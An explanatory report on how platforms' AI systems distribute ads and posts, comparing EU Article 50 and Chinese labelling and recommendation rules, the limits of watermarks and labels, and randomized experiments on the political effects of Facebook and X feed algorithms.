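# Accountability for AI that decides who sees content, not what it says

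## How an AI system decides who sees a message

Social media platforms use AI systems to choose which people see an item, in what order and how often. These choices are called *distribution*, and they cover advertisements as well as ordinary posts. Distribution is separate from creating the item, and software decides who sees it whether a person or an AI model made it. Text, images, audio and video produced by an AI model are called *generated content*.

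Many early platforms put the newest post at the top, but few services now rely on that order alone (Withrow and Weissmann, 2025, *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms*). Advertising has moved in the same direction. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sells a suite of automated ad settings called Advantage+. An advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and some pictures and text, and Meta's software picks who sees which version of the ad, where and at what price (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Advantage+*).

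### Four steps between a message and its readers

Suppose a training centre announces a course by posting a notice on its Facebook page and paying to run the same notice as an ad. Four steps determine what the notice contains and who sees it. Generation produces the words and the picture. *Targeting* is the advertiser's choice of which people are eligible to see the ad, and *ad delivery* is the platform's automated choice of which eligible people see it. Feed ranking gives the unpaid post its place in each user's feed. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public description of the software, feed ranking covers only unpaid posts, and a separate system handles ads.

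| Step | Who controls it | Data it uses | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | The author or advertiser, often with an AI tool | Instructions, existing text and pictures | The item itself, which any reader can copy |
| Targeting | The advertiser, within limits the platform sets | Location, age, interests, customer lists | A list of settings |
| Ad delivery | The platform | Bids, ad quality, predictions from past behaviour | Totals for the advertiser; bids and predictions stay inside the platform |
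| Feed ranking | The platform, with some controls for the user | What each user has viewed, liked, shared or hidden | Internal scores and logs; a general description for the public |

One company can now carry out most of these steps. Hale (2026), in *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*, reports that advertisers will need to provide only context and guidance. Even then, a reader can save the finished ad and send it to a regulator, but has no comparable record of how the ad reached them.

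An advertiser's intentions used to be easiest to see in its targeting. Meta's *Audiences Overview* describes two approaches. With specific targeting, the advertiser sets fairly strict limits on who sees the ad. It can upload a list of customers' email addresses and phone numbers to create a "custom audience", or ask Meta to find people who resemble those customers, a "lookalike audience". With broad targeting, the advertiser gives little more than a location or an age limit and leaves the delivery system to find the audience.

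Even specific targeting choices may not bind the platform. Meta's *Advantage+ audience* describes an automated setting that searches beyond the advertiser's inputs and treats only location, minimum age, language and excluded custom audiences as fixed. An advertiser can still enter an age range of 25 to 35, but Meta keeps the maximum age at 65 and treats the range as what Rijo calls a suggestion. The setting is on by default in common set-ups. A list of targeting settings may therefore describe a narrower audience than the one the platform searched. Rijo traces the change to Apple's privacy rules of April 2021, which removed most of the device identifiers that Meta had used to follow a person from an ad to a purchase. Meta replaced them with modelling that needs more data than any single advertiser has.

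### The ad auction

Each time a person scrolls towards an ad slot, the ad delivery system runs an auction to fill it. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Meta engineers, describes how the system gathers the ads that could go to that person, narrows them down in ranking stages and enters the rest in the auction. Rijo reports that Meta's retrieval system, Andromeda, cuts tens of millions of candidate ads to thousands while the page loads. Retrieving and ranking those thousands takes milliseconds, according to Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026).

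The ad with the highest total value wins. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. The quality score estimates how good the ad's text and image are. Multiplying the bid by the action rate turns a price per click into a value per showing, which Meta's *Bidding overview* calls an effective bid.

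In an invented example of the formula, the training centre bids 10 for a click, and its ad has a quality score of 0.05. Two users, Ana and Ben, fit the ad's targeting. The platform's model predicts a 0.02 chance that Ana will click and a 0.01 chance that Ben will. For each of them, the best rival ad has a total value of 0.20.

- For Ana, the centre's ad scores 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25. It beats the rival, and she sees it.
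- For Ben, it scores 10 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.15. It loses, and he sees the rival ad.

The centre targeted both people with the same text, and the outcomes differed only because of a prediction about each of them. To reach Ben, the centre would have to bid more than 15 or raise its quality score above 0.10. In practice it could not calculate this because, as Imana and colleagues explain, Meta's machine learning controls all three numbers and the advertiser sees none of them. Advertisers generally set a budget, and the platform bids on their behalf for each person without reporting the individual bids.

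The same process that chose between Ana and Ben also applies to thousands of people. If the model predicts lower click rates for women than for men, the system will show the ad disproportionately to men, even though the advertiser made both eligible. *Skew* is a difference between the make-up of the people eligible to see an item and the make-up of those who see it. In 2022, Meta and the US Department of Justice reached a settlement over skewed housing ads. Skew can occur even when nobody intends to exclude anyone and the predicted click rates are accurate.

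Meta trains its main ad-ranking model, GEM, on the content of ads and on users' engagement with both ads and unpaid posts (Meta, 2025). What Ana does in her ordinary feed can therefore affect which ads she sees.

### How a feed ranks posts

A *recommender system* is software that selects and orders items for each user, and a feed algorithm is one that fills a social media feed. According to Meta, Facebook's works in four stages. It gathers a portion of the public posts available, collects signals about them and about the user, predicts how the user would respond to each post, and sorts the posts by predicted value. The predictions include how long the user will look at a post, and whether the user will like it, share it or take a screenshot. When there are too many items for the full calculation, a lightweight model narrows them down first. In Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, such a model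 picks about 1,000 videos for the heavier models to rank.

Turning many predictions into one ranking requires deciding how much each response is worth. X (2026), formerly Twitter, has published the form of its calculation along with code for its "For You" feed. A model based on Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, estimates the probability of 15 actions for each post, including likes, replies, reposts, blocks and reports. The post's score is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by a weight, with negative weights for unwelcome actions such as blocks and reports.

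The weights matter as much as the predictions. In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a report −50. A post of holiday photographs scores 0.20 if the predicted probabilities that the reader will like, reply to or report it are 0.10, 0.01 and 0. An argumentative post with probabilities of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.002 scores 0.35 and ranks first. If a reply had a weight of 2 instead, the order would reverse even though the posts and predictions were the same, because the photographs would score 0.12 and the argumentative post 0.03.

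X does not disclose the current weights in its ranking formula. Under the weights it published in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 reposts, and a reply that the original author answered counted as much as 75, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X left the weights out of its January 2026 code release "for security reasons" and also withheld the training data and the model. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that auditing the feed from this code was not really possible. In May 2026 X added a miniature trained version of the model, so outsiders can at least run the process from end to end, but the published description of the formula still has no numbers.

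The switch to learned ranking made the code less informative in another way. Earlier versions openly favored Musk's posts, as Gregor Wiedemann notes in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. An outsider reading the code can find a hand-written rule like that, but not a preference that a model has learned from data. Thickstun thinks even the company's engineers understand less and less about how the system makes these decisions.

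A learned ranking system's past choices also shape its later data, because users can react only to what appears on their screens. Meta treats viewing a post as a signal, alongside likes and comments. Its Facebook models use the number of recommended posts a user has viewed in the past day, week and two weeks, and how often people like a creator's posts relative to how often those posts appeared.

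Suppose the model predicts that Ana will like 6% of posts about cycling and 5% of posts about gardening, when she would actually like 9% of the gardening posts. If it shows her only cycling, it collects no evidence about gardening that could correct the error. The auction has the same weakness. Ben never saw the training centre's ad, so his behaviour cannot confirm or correct the estimate that kept it from him. Other information can correct such errors, since models also learn from people with similar habits, Meta mixes in unfamiliar posts to help users explore, and users can hide a post or ask for fewer like it. How far these measures offset the effect has to be tested empirically, because the design alone does not show it.

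### Four questions about accountability

Accountability for any of these steps depends on four questions: who owes a duty, what that party must show, to whom, and what follows a breach. As a simple example, PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that in January 2026 Musk promised to publish, within seven days and then every month, all the code that determines which posts and ads X users see. X owed the duty and had to show its code to anyone who wanted to look. The promise itself set no consequence for a late or incomplete release.

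Laws can supply the missing answers in several ways. Singh's *Regulating Platform Algorithms*, written when the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act were still proposals, sorts the ideas then before EU and US lawmakers into five groups: privacy controls, disclosure, internal or independent evaluation, changes to platforms' protection from liability, and bans on harmful algorithms. Most of these answer only some of the four questions. A disclosure rule specifies what a company must show and to whom, but has little force without a penalty. Liability adds a penalty, but a person who wants to sue still needs evidence that the platform holds.

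People disagree about whether platforms should owe such duties at all. Singh holds that self-regulation has produced very little accountability. But Withrow and Weissmann, who write for the R Street Institute, a US think tank, argue that heavy regulation of ranking invites government control over the flow of information. They add that personalisation is often the whole point of a service, as with an app that suggests nearby hiking trails. Their objection is stronger against rules on what a platform may recommend than against a duty to report who saw an ad, because reporting does not change the ranking.

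### Why distribution is harder to inspect than content

Reviewers can check a piece of content by looking at the same copy of it, for example to see whether an AI-generated picture carries a label required by law. They have no shared copy to check when they review how content is distributed on Meta's platforms, because each user sees a different feed. Each feed also changes from day to day, partly because the user has done new things and partly because Meta frequently changes its models.

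The skew also cannot be seen in any single showing of an ad. Suppose that equal numbers of men and women are eligible to see the training centre's ad, and that 700 of the 1,000 people who see it are men. Each showing looks ordinary, and nothing is wrong with the ad's wording. A small sample would not reveal the problem either, because chance alone would produce seven or more men among ten viewers about one time in six. Among 1,000 viewers, chance would almost never produce 700 men. Timmaraju and colleagues therefore measure skew across all the showings of an ad.

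That measurement requires information that outsiders seldom have. They need to know the gender or racial make-up of both the eligible audience and the actual one. Meta itself has to estimate race from surnames and postcodes. Imana and colleagues point out that even the independent reviewer of Meta's housing ads works from totals that Meta supplies and has no access to its internal data.

Even when an audience is plainly lopsided, a regulator also cannot tell from the count alone which party to hold responsible. The count would be the same 700 men whether the training centre uploaded a customer list of mostly men, other advertisers outbid it for women, or the platform's model predicted that women would not click.

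## Labels on AI-generated content in the EU and China

EU law specifies in advance which party is responsible for generated content. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, divides duties between providers and deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system under its own authority and not only for private purposes. If the training centre in the earlier example made the picture for its ad with an AI image generator, the company that makes the generator would be the provider and the centre the deployer.

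### The duties in Article 50

Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable form so that others can detect that it is artificial. The article, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, requires techniques that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, and it lets providers take cost into account. It exempts tools that assist with standard editing and tools that do not substantially change the user's input. A program that only corrects spelling would presumably be exempt.

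Deployers must give a visible notice in two cases. One is deepfakes, which the law firm Stephenson Harwood summarises as AI-made or altered images, recordings or videos that resemble an existing person, object, place, entity or event and would falsely appear authentic. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the duty does not cover content that defies the laws of physics, because no reasonable viewer would think it was real. For plainly artistic, satirical or fictional works, the deployer has to disclose only that the work contains such content, in a way that does not spoil the work.

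The other case is text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The exception here is wide, because no notice is required if the text has had either human review or editorial control, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper can therefore publish AI-drafted articles without a label if an editor reviews them first.

Article 50 has two more duties. Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) extend this to AI agents that book, buy or negotiate, which should disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation systems must tell the people exposed to them that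 the systems are in use. This duty doesn't cover a feed that predicts users' reactions from clicks and viewing times, because the AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring feelings from biometric data such as a face or a voice. All four duties have exceptions for law enforcement.

The guidelines also list recommender systems among the systems that do not interact directly with people, so the chatbot duty does not apply to them. Under the guidelines, a platform that only spreads content made by others is not a deployer. The European Commission "strongly encourages" such platforms to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 does not require it. A private individual who makes a deepfake and posts it on social media in a purely personal capacity does not have to add a visible label, although the provider of the tool must still have marked the file.

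Suppose the training centre's AI-made picture shows one of its real teachers in a classroom that does not exist. The image generator's provider has to mark the file, and the centre has to label the picture. The ad's text probably needs no label, since a course announcement is hardly a matter of public interest. If the centre used Meta's own image generator, Meta would be the provider and would have to mark the file. Article 50 would impose no duty on Meta for its other contribution, the choice to show the ad to Ana and not to Ben.

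### What has applied since August 2026

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. A late amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers until 2 December 2026 to start marking output from generators already on the market by 2 August. That extension has ended, so the marking duty now covers both old and new systems. Deployers had no extension for visible labels.

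The European Commission's guidance came late. According to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines were still a draft on 20 July and would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. On its website, the Commission now offers translations and describes the guidelines as adopted. Even after adoption, they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

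A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026, gives more practical detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, have assessed it as adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). Companies can sign a section for providers, a section for deployers, or both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the section for providers. The Commission's list of signatories did not include xAI, whose Grok model makes images for users of X.

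Signatories will face lighter supervision, with the European Commission focusing on whether they follow the code. Non-signatories have to show national authorities that their own measures are adequate, as the law firm PLMJ explains. But signing does not prove compliance, because the recitals of the Digital Omnibus state that such codes give no presumption of conformity. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm William Fry.

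Meta signed, but warned that a growing number of different labels could overwhelm people, according to PPC Land (2026). Meta has an interest in fewer duties, but its warning has some merit. A reader who sees labels on retouched holiday pictures all day may no longer notice them when a fabricated speech appears.

### How marks work and how they get lost

The code calls for providers to mark content with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. A third technique, fingerprinting or logging, is optional and needs a database of past outputs, as the picture-industry association CEPIC notes. The code combines techniques because each fails under different conditions.

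Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound. To sign it, the image generator writes a short record stating that the picture is AI-generated. It then computes a *hash*, a string of digits that changes if any part of the picture changes, and uses a secret key to create a signature from the record and the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check where the record came from and whether someone has altered the picture since. The code requires the record to be tamper-evident and, where possible, time-stamped. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, says that C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a file came from, is the only existing technology that meets the code's description.

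Metadata can be lost because it is stored alongside the picture rather than in it. A screenshot copies the image without the metadata, and many online services strip metadata when they compress an upload. A signature can expose forged or altered metadata, but it cannot show that missing metadata was ever there.

A watermark is part of the content. In an image, the generator adds a pattern that a detector can recognise by changing many pixel values by amounts too small to see. A screenshot usually keeps enough of the pattern for the detector to recognise it. Heavy cropping, strong compression or a pass through a second image model can destroy it.

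A text watermark works through word choice. In a simple scheme, a secret key sorts the vocabulary into two halves that ordinary writing uses about equally, and the model chooses words from one half more often. Suppose a watermarked text of 200 words contains 140 from the favoured half. An ordinary text of that length would contain about 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. If each word were an independent coin toss, fewer than one in 100 million texts would contain at least 140.

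If someone rewrites half of the words without knowing the key, the untouched half still has about 70 favoured words and the rewritten half has about 50, or 120 in total. Chance produces a count that high in about one of every 350 human-written texts, so a detector that flagged the rewritten text would also flag those. A detector strict enough to avoid flagging human writing would miss the rewritten text. Short texts are even harder to classify. In a 20-word ad, the same 70% share means 14 favoured words, a count that chance alone produces about one time in 17.

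A detector also has to be set up to look for a specific watermark pattern, so a platform needs fewer detectors when more companies share a technique. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners in Google's work on its SynthID watermark. But anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can remove the step that adds the watermark.

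A mark that survives is good evidence that an item is artificial, but its absence is weak evidence that the item is not. A regulator can still test compliance without the provider's help by generating a thousand pictures, editing them in ordinary ways and counting how many marks remain.

### What platforms' own rules cover

Since Article 50 doesn't require platforms that only spread content to label it, labelling there depends largely on the platforms' own rules. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, studied these rules at 40 popular social media platforms, from Facebook and TikTok to DeviantArt and Stack Overflow. Between April and June 2025, they used a web scraper to collect 2,518 pages from the platforms' terms of service, community guidelines, help pages and official blogs. From these they kept 431 passages about AI-generated content on the platform.

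About two-thirds of the platforms explicitly described how they govern AI-generated content. The rest relied on their general content rules. Most platforms that addressed the subject either applied existing bans to AI-generated material, or labelled it and required users to disclose it, or both. Fewer restricted content because it was AI-generated or limited how people could earn money from it. Those that did tended to be sites for creative work or sharing knowledge, where who made something affects its value. Some platforms also put safeguards on their own AI tools or let users control how much AI content appeared in their feeds.

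Only that last group of measures affects how content is distributed, and it leaves the choice to the user. The study covers platforms' written policies, which may differ from what they enforce. It also predates Article 50's start date and China's labelling rules, so some platforms have probably revised their policies since.

### Whether a label weakens a message

The European Commission says the purposes of the Article 50 duties include helping people make informed decisions and reducing deception and manipulation. Experiments suggest that a label can help people make informed decisions without doing much to reduce deception or manipulation.

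Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Participants were assigned at random to be told that an expert AI model had written the message, that a human policy expert had written it, or nothing about the author. On average, the messages moved people's views of the policy by 9.74 percentage points. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far people changed their minds, how accurate they judged the message to be or whether they meant to share it. The result held across political parties, ages and levels of education.

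Labels on news headlines have had more effect. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with a total of 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label lowered both the perceived accuracy of a headline and people's willingness to share it. A "false" label caused a drop about three times as large. The "AI-generated" label had this effect whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or a machine had written it, so it made accurate headlines less credible too. Participants assumed that an AI had written the labelled headlines without human supervision.

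The two findings are compatible. A policy message contains arguments, which a reader can weigh without trusting the author. A headline usually makes a claim without arguments, so a reader who cannot check it has little besides the source to judge it by. If that explanation is right, labels will matter most for items that people must take on trust, including the realistic pictures and recordings that Article 50 calls deepfakes, and least for AI-written persuasion. Neither experiment tested labels in a real feed, where people scroll past most items in a second or two and may not read the label.

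### Two Chinese regimes under one regulator

China regulates content and distribution through separate rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China was the lead agency for both, and other ministries co-signed them. The provisions on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022, and the measures on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025.

China's labelling measures, like Article 50 of the EU AI Act, require two kinds of label. An explicit label is one people can see or hear, such as a line of text on a picture or a spoken notice in a recording. An implicit label is stored in the file's metadata and identifies the service that generated the content. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

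China's rules differ from the EU's mainly in what they require after a file leaves the generator. Chinese platforms must check the metadata of uploads. If they find an implicit label, they must add a visible notice that the item is AI-generated. If they find no label but the user declares the item to be AI-generated, the notice must say that it may be. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects other traces of AI, the notice must say that the item is suspected to be AI-generated. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously delete, alter or forge a label. Users can ask the provider of a generator for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a log of the request for at least six months.

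Gao and colleagues described China's measures as the only nationwide rules, at the time they wrote, that strictly required labels on all kinds of AI content wherever it circulated publicly online. The measures close a gap in the EU's rules by placing duties on both private individuals who post deepfakes and the platforms that carry them. They cannot overcome the technical limits of labeling, because a screenshot removes the metadata in China just as it does in the EU, and the platform then has to rely on the user's honesty or its own detector.

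The 2022 provisions govern how services choose who sees what. Services must tell users that they use recommendation algorithms, and must publish the algorithms' basic principles and main workings. They must offer either a version that does not depend on the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. Users can also select or delete the tags the service has attached to them. Services may not record illegal or harmful topics as keywords in a user's interests and then recommend content on that basis. They also may not charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits.

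Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms within ten working days of launch. They must state the type of algorithm and where they use it, and submit a self-assessment report. The agency published its first batch of 30 registered algorithms in August 2022, including systems from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok. The public saw only short summaries of the filings the agency received.

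The four questions of accountability get different answers under the three sets of rules:

| | EU, Article 50 | China, labelling measures | China, recommendation provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes a duty | Providers and professional deployers | Generators, platforms and users who post | Services that use recommendation algorithms |
| What they must show | That an item is artificial | That an item is, may be or is suspected to be artificial | How the algorithm works in outline, and how to turn it off |
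| To whom | Viewers, and anyone with a detector | Viewers and platforms | Users in outline, the regulator in more detail |
| What follows a breach | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Penalties under other laws | Warnings, orders, suspended updates, fines of up to 100,000 yuan |

The fines for a misused recommendation algorithm are trivial for a large company, so the pressure comes mainly from the agency's power to order changes and halt updates. A service has to explain its general method and review its own results, but it need not tell anyone outside who saw a particular ad, which is what matters in a case of skew. Even if Ben used the off switch, he would not learn that the training centre's ad had existed. Registration does give the regulator a named company and a description on file before any complaint arrives.

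The same provisions instruct services to present content in line with "mainstream values" in prominent places such as home pages and lists of trending topics. Withrow and Weissmann fear this kind of government control over ranking.

### The dispute over separate rules

Not everyone agrees that generated content needs its own rules. In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, Abiri argues that chatbots and image generators are the next stage of a development that began with search engines and social media. All of them use algorithms to shape what people read and depend on large stores of data, and a few global companies control most of them. They also cause related problems, such as the loss of local gatekeepers and the growth of echo chambers, in which people mostly meet views they already hold. Abiri concludes that one approach should cover generative AI, search engines and social media.

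Abiri objects that the AI Act sorts systems by measurable risk. This approach works for a discriminatory hiring tool, but does little about business models that reward engagement over accuracy, or about companies with no ties to the communities they serve. Abiri therefore prefers the EU's Digital Services Act, written for online platforms. Abiri also proposes stronger competition, changes to liability and a duty on companies to act in their users' interests.

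Fisher, Howard and Kira (2024), in *Moderating Synthetic Content*, consider what a platform should do about an individual item, such as a faked recording of a politician discussing election fraud. They argue that the platform should enforce its existing rules and decide whether a post stays up based on its harmfulness, not its origin. A ban on all synthetic content would fail because platforms cannot reliably detect it, and a ban would also remove much valuable content, such as satire or an accessible summary of a new law. Special rules for AI content run into the same detection problem, and a false claim about an election does the same kind of harm whether a person or an AI produced it.

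Fisher and colleagues welcome labels because people have an interest in knowing the source of what they read. But they call labelling a highly limited solution, since dishonest users will not label their posts and will choose tools that leave no watermark, and since a correctly labelled image can still depict abuse or spread a hateful stereotype. The tests of watermarks and labels above mostly support these objections. The best reply is that labels and removal rules serve different purposes. For example, a synthetic video of a real politician saying something harmless breaks no rule, but viewers may still want to know that the politician never said it.

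Both positions are against building a regime around AI output as such, but they differ on where the problem lies. On one view, it lies in particular items, so enforcing content rules is enough and how an item was produced hardly matters. On the other, it lies in the systems that decide what people see, and would remain even if a platform removed every harmful post. The training centre's ad is an example, since no content rule would catch its skewed audience.

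Abiri's unified approach could in principle cover that ad, but investigators would still need the platform's delivery logs as well as a copy of the ad. China's 2022 provisions already put generating, ranking and personalised recommendation under a single definition, but the agency still wrote separate labelling rules three years later. The EU is moving slightly in the opposite direction. Under the Digital Omnibus, the Commission itself supervises AI systems built into the largest platforms and search engines, and the European Parliament and Council made the Digital Services Act's risk assessments and audits the starting point for examining those systems.

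## Experiments on whether feed algorithms change political attitudes

Showing a job or course ad to a skewed audience does harm even if the ad persuades nobody, because some people never learn of the offer. For political posts, the case for supervising a feed depends more on whether the feed affects what people believe. Surveys of people who use different feeds cannot settle this, because those people may already have had different politics when they chose their feeds. Researchers therefore assign feeds at random. The simplest comparison is between a platform's own algorithm and a *chronological feed*, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

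### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, while on Facebook they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. The chronological feeds did not significantly change their political knowledge, their positions on issues or their *affective polarisation*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one.

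Related experiments with Meta hid reshared posts, showed people less content from like-minded sources or removed political ads. According to Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, none of these changes affected polarisation or other political attitudes either. The experiments could still have missed small effects. *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, a post on a statistics blog, points out that the Meta papers weighted their results to represent US users in general, which made the estimates less precise.

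Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Guess works, reports that Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons, and that the academics had the final say over what they published. But Meta controlled the feed used for comparison and changed it during the experiment.

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Guess and colleagues had not reported 63 emergency "break-glass" changes that Meta made to Facebook's algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with Guess and colleagues' experiment.

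The emergency changes could account for roughly half of the difference that Guess and colleagues reported between the two feeds. They found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, so if the chronological feed's share is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's was about 59. If the emergency changes caused the entire 24% drop and applied throughout the experiment, the algorithmic feed's share without them would have been 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78, which reduces the gap from 41 to 22. The true correction is probably smaller, because the drop began only on election day, nearly six weeks into the experiment.

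The original authors answered in a letter to *Science*, which had published their study. They had already written in the paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. According to Courthouse News, the study's independent observer, Michael Wagner, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

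The criticism weakens the finding about misinformation more than the finding about attitudes. Even so, the experiment compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta was temporarily making more cautious, so it can't show what effect the ordinary algorithm would have had. Outsiders can't correct for this because Meta has not disclosed the exact timing and effects of most of the changes. Facebook's feed has also changed since 2020, as the title of *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) indicates.

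### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments took the algorithm away from people who already used it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested turning the algorithm on for people who had not been using it. The researchers did not need X's cooperation, because the site lets users choose between an algorithmic "For You" feed and a chronological "Following" feed.

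The polling company YouGov recruited US adults who used X at least several times a month. In July 2023, 6,043 of them completed a first survey, which asked which feed they were using. About 76% of the final sample had been using the algorithmic feed, X's default. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them $2.50 to stay on it and complete a second survey. About seven weeks later, 4,965 people completed the second survey. By then Elon Musk had owned the company for most of a year but had not yet endorsed Donald Trump for president.

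Some people had to switch feeds and others kept the one they had, which produced four groups:

| | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
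| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The effect of switching the algorithm on is the difference between the first two groups. People who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. The margins of error are wide. The 95% confidence interval for the Trump question, for example, runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points.

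One or two of several questions could show a difference by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues combined all the answers on policy and current events into a single index. The index moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. Costa calls the changes "small but meaningful" in *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, a summary from Gauthier's university.

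Switching the algorithm on did not significantly change which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these loyalties are too settled to change in a few weeks. An independent could come to distrust the Trump investigations, or care more about immigration, without identifying more with either party.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on any of the political measures. Three times as many people had started with the algorithm on as with it off, so a lack of participants does not explain the difference. If switching off had undone the effect of switching on, the combined index would have moved by −0.12. It moved by 0.017, and the reported significance level implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06.

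The table also shows a suggestive pattern on the three political questions. People who had chosen the chronological feed and kept it differed from the other three groups, which had similar results. Seven weeks on the algorithmic feed brought people who switched to it to about the level of those who had used it all along. But starting feeds were not randomly assigned, so comparisons between the left and right halves of the table are weaker evidence than comparisons within each half.

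### Why switching off changed so little

To find out what the algorithm promoted, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Several hundred did, and a language model classified the posts, about 268,000 from each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feeds and 17.1% of the algorithmic ones. Liberal posts were more common than conservative posts in both, but their share rose less, from 32.0% to 33.0%. The largest change was in posts from news organisations, which fell from 26.7% to 11.3%, while posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

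The proposed explanation for the lasting effect is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. Suppose Ana switches from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one, sees a post by a conservative activist she has never heard of, and follows the account. If she later switches back, she will still see the activist's posts, because a chronological feed shows everything from the accounts she follows. Most people who start on the algorithmic feed have already followed accounts it showed them, so they keep seeing posts from those accounts after they switch it off.

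Some of the data fit this account well. Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised the share following a conservative account from 8.0% to 11.7%. The researchers also examined the chronological feeds of people assigned to the algorithm. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher in these feeds than in the feeds of people who kept the chronological setting throughout. There was no such difference before the experiment. People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

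But nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the persistence in Ana's story is an inference from two different groups of people. The evidence on following is also thin, because only 556 of those who started on the chronological feed shared their account names, and the rise of 3.7 points corresponds to about ten people. More people changed their view of Zelensky than started following a conservative account, so following probably explains only part of the effect. The rest may have come directly from what the algorithm showed them during the seven weeks.

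Gauthier and colleagues find some support for this explanation in experiments that paid people to leave Facebook. In 2018, leaving reduced political polarisation. The explanation predicts a larger effect from leaving than from changing the feed, because people who leave lose the accounts they follow as well as the algorithm.

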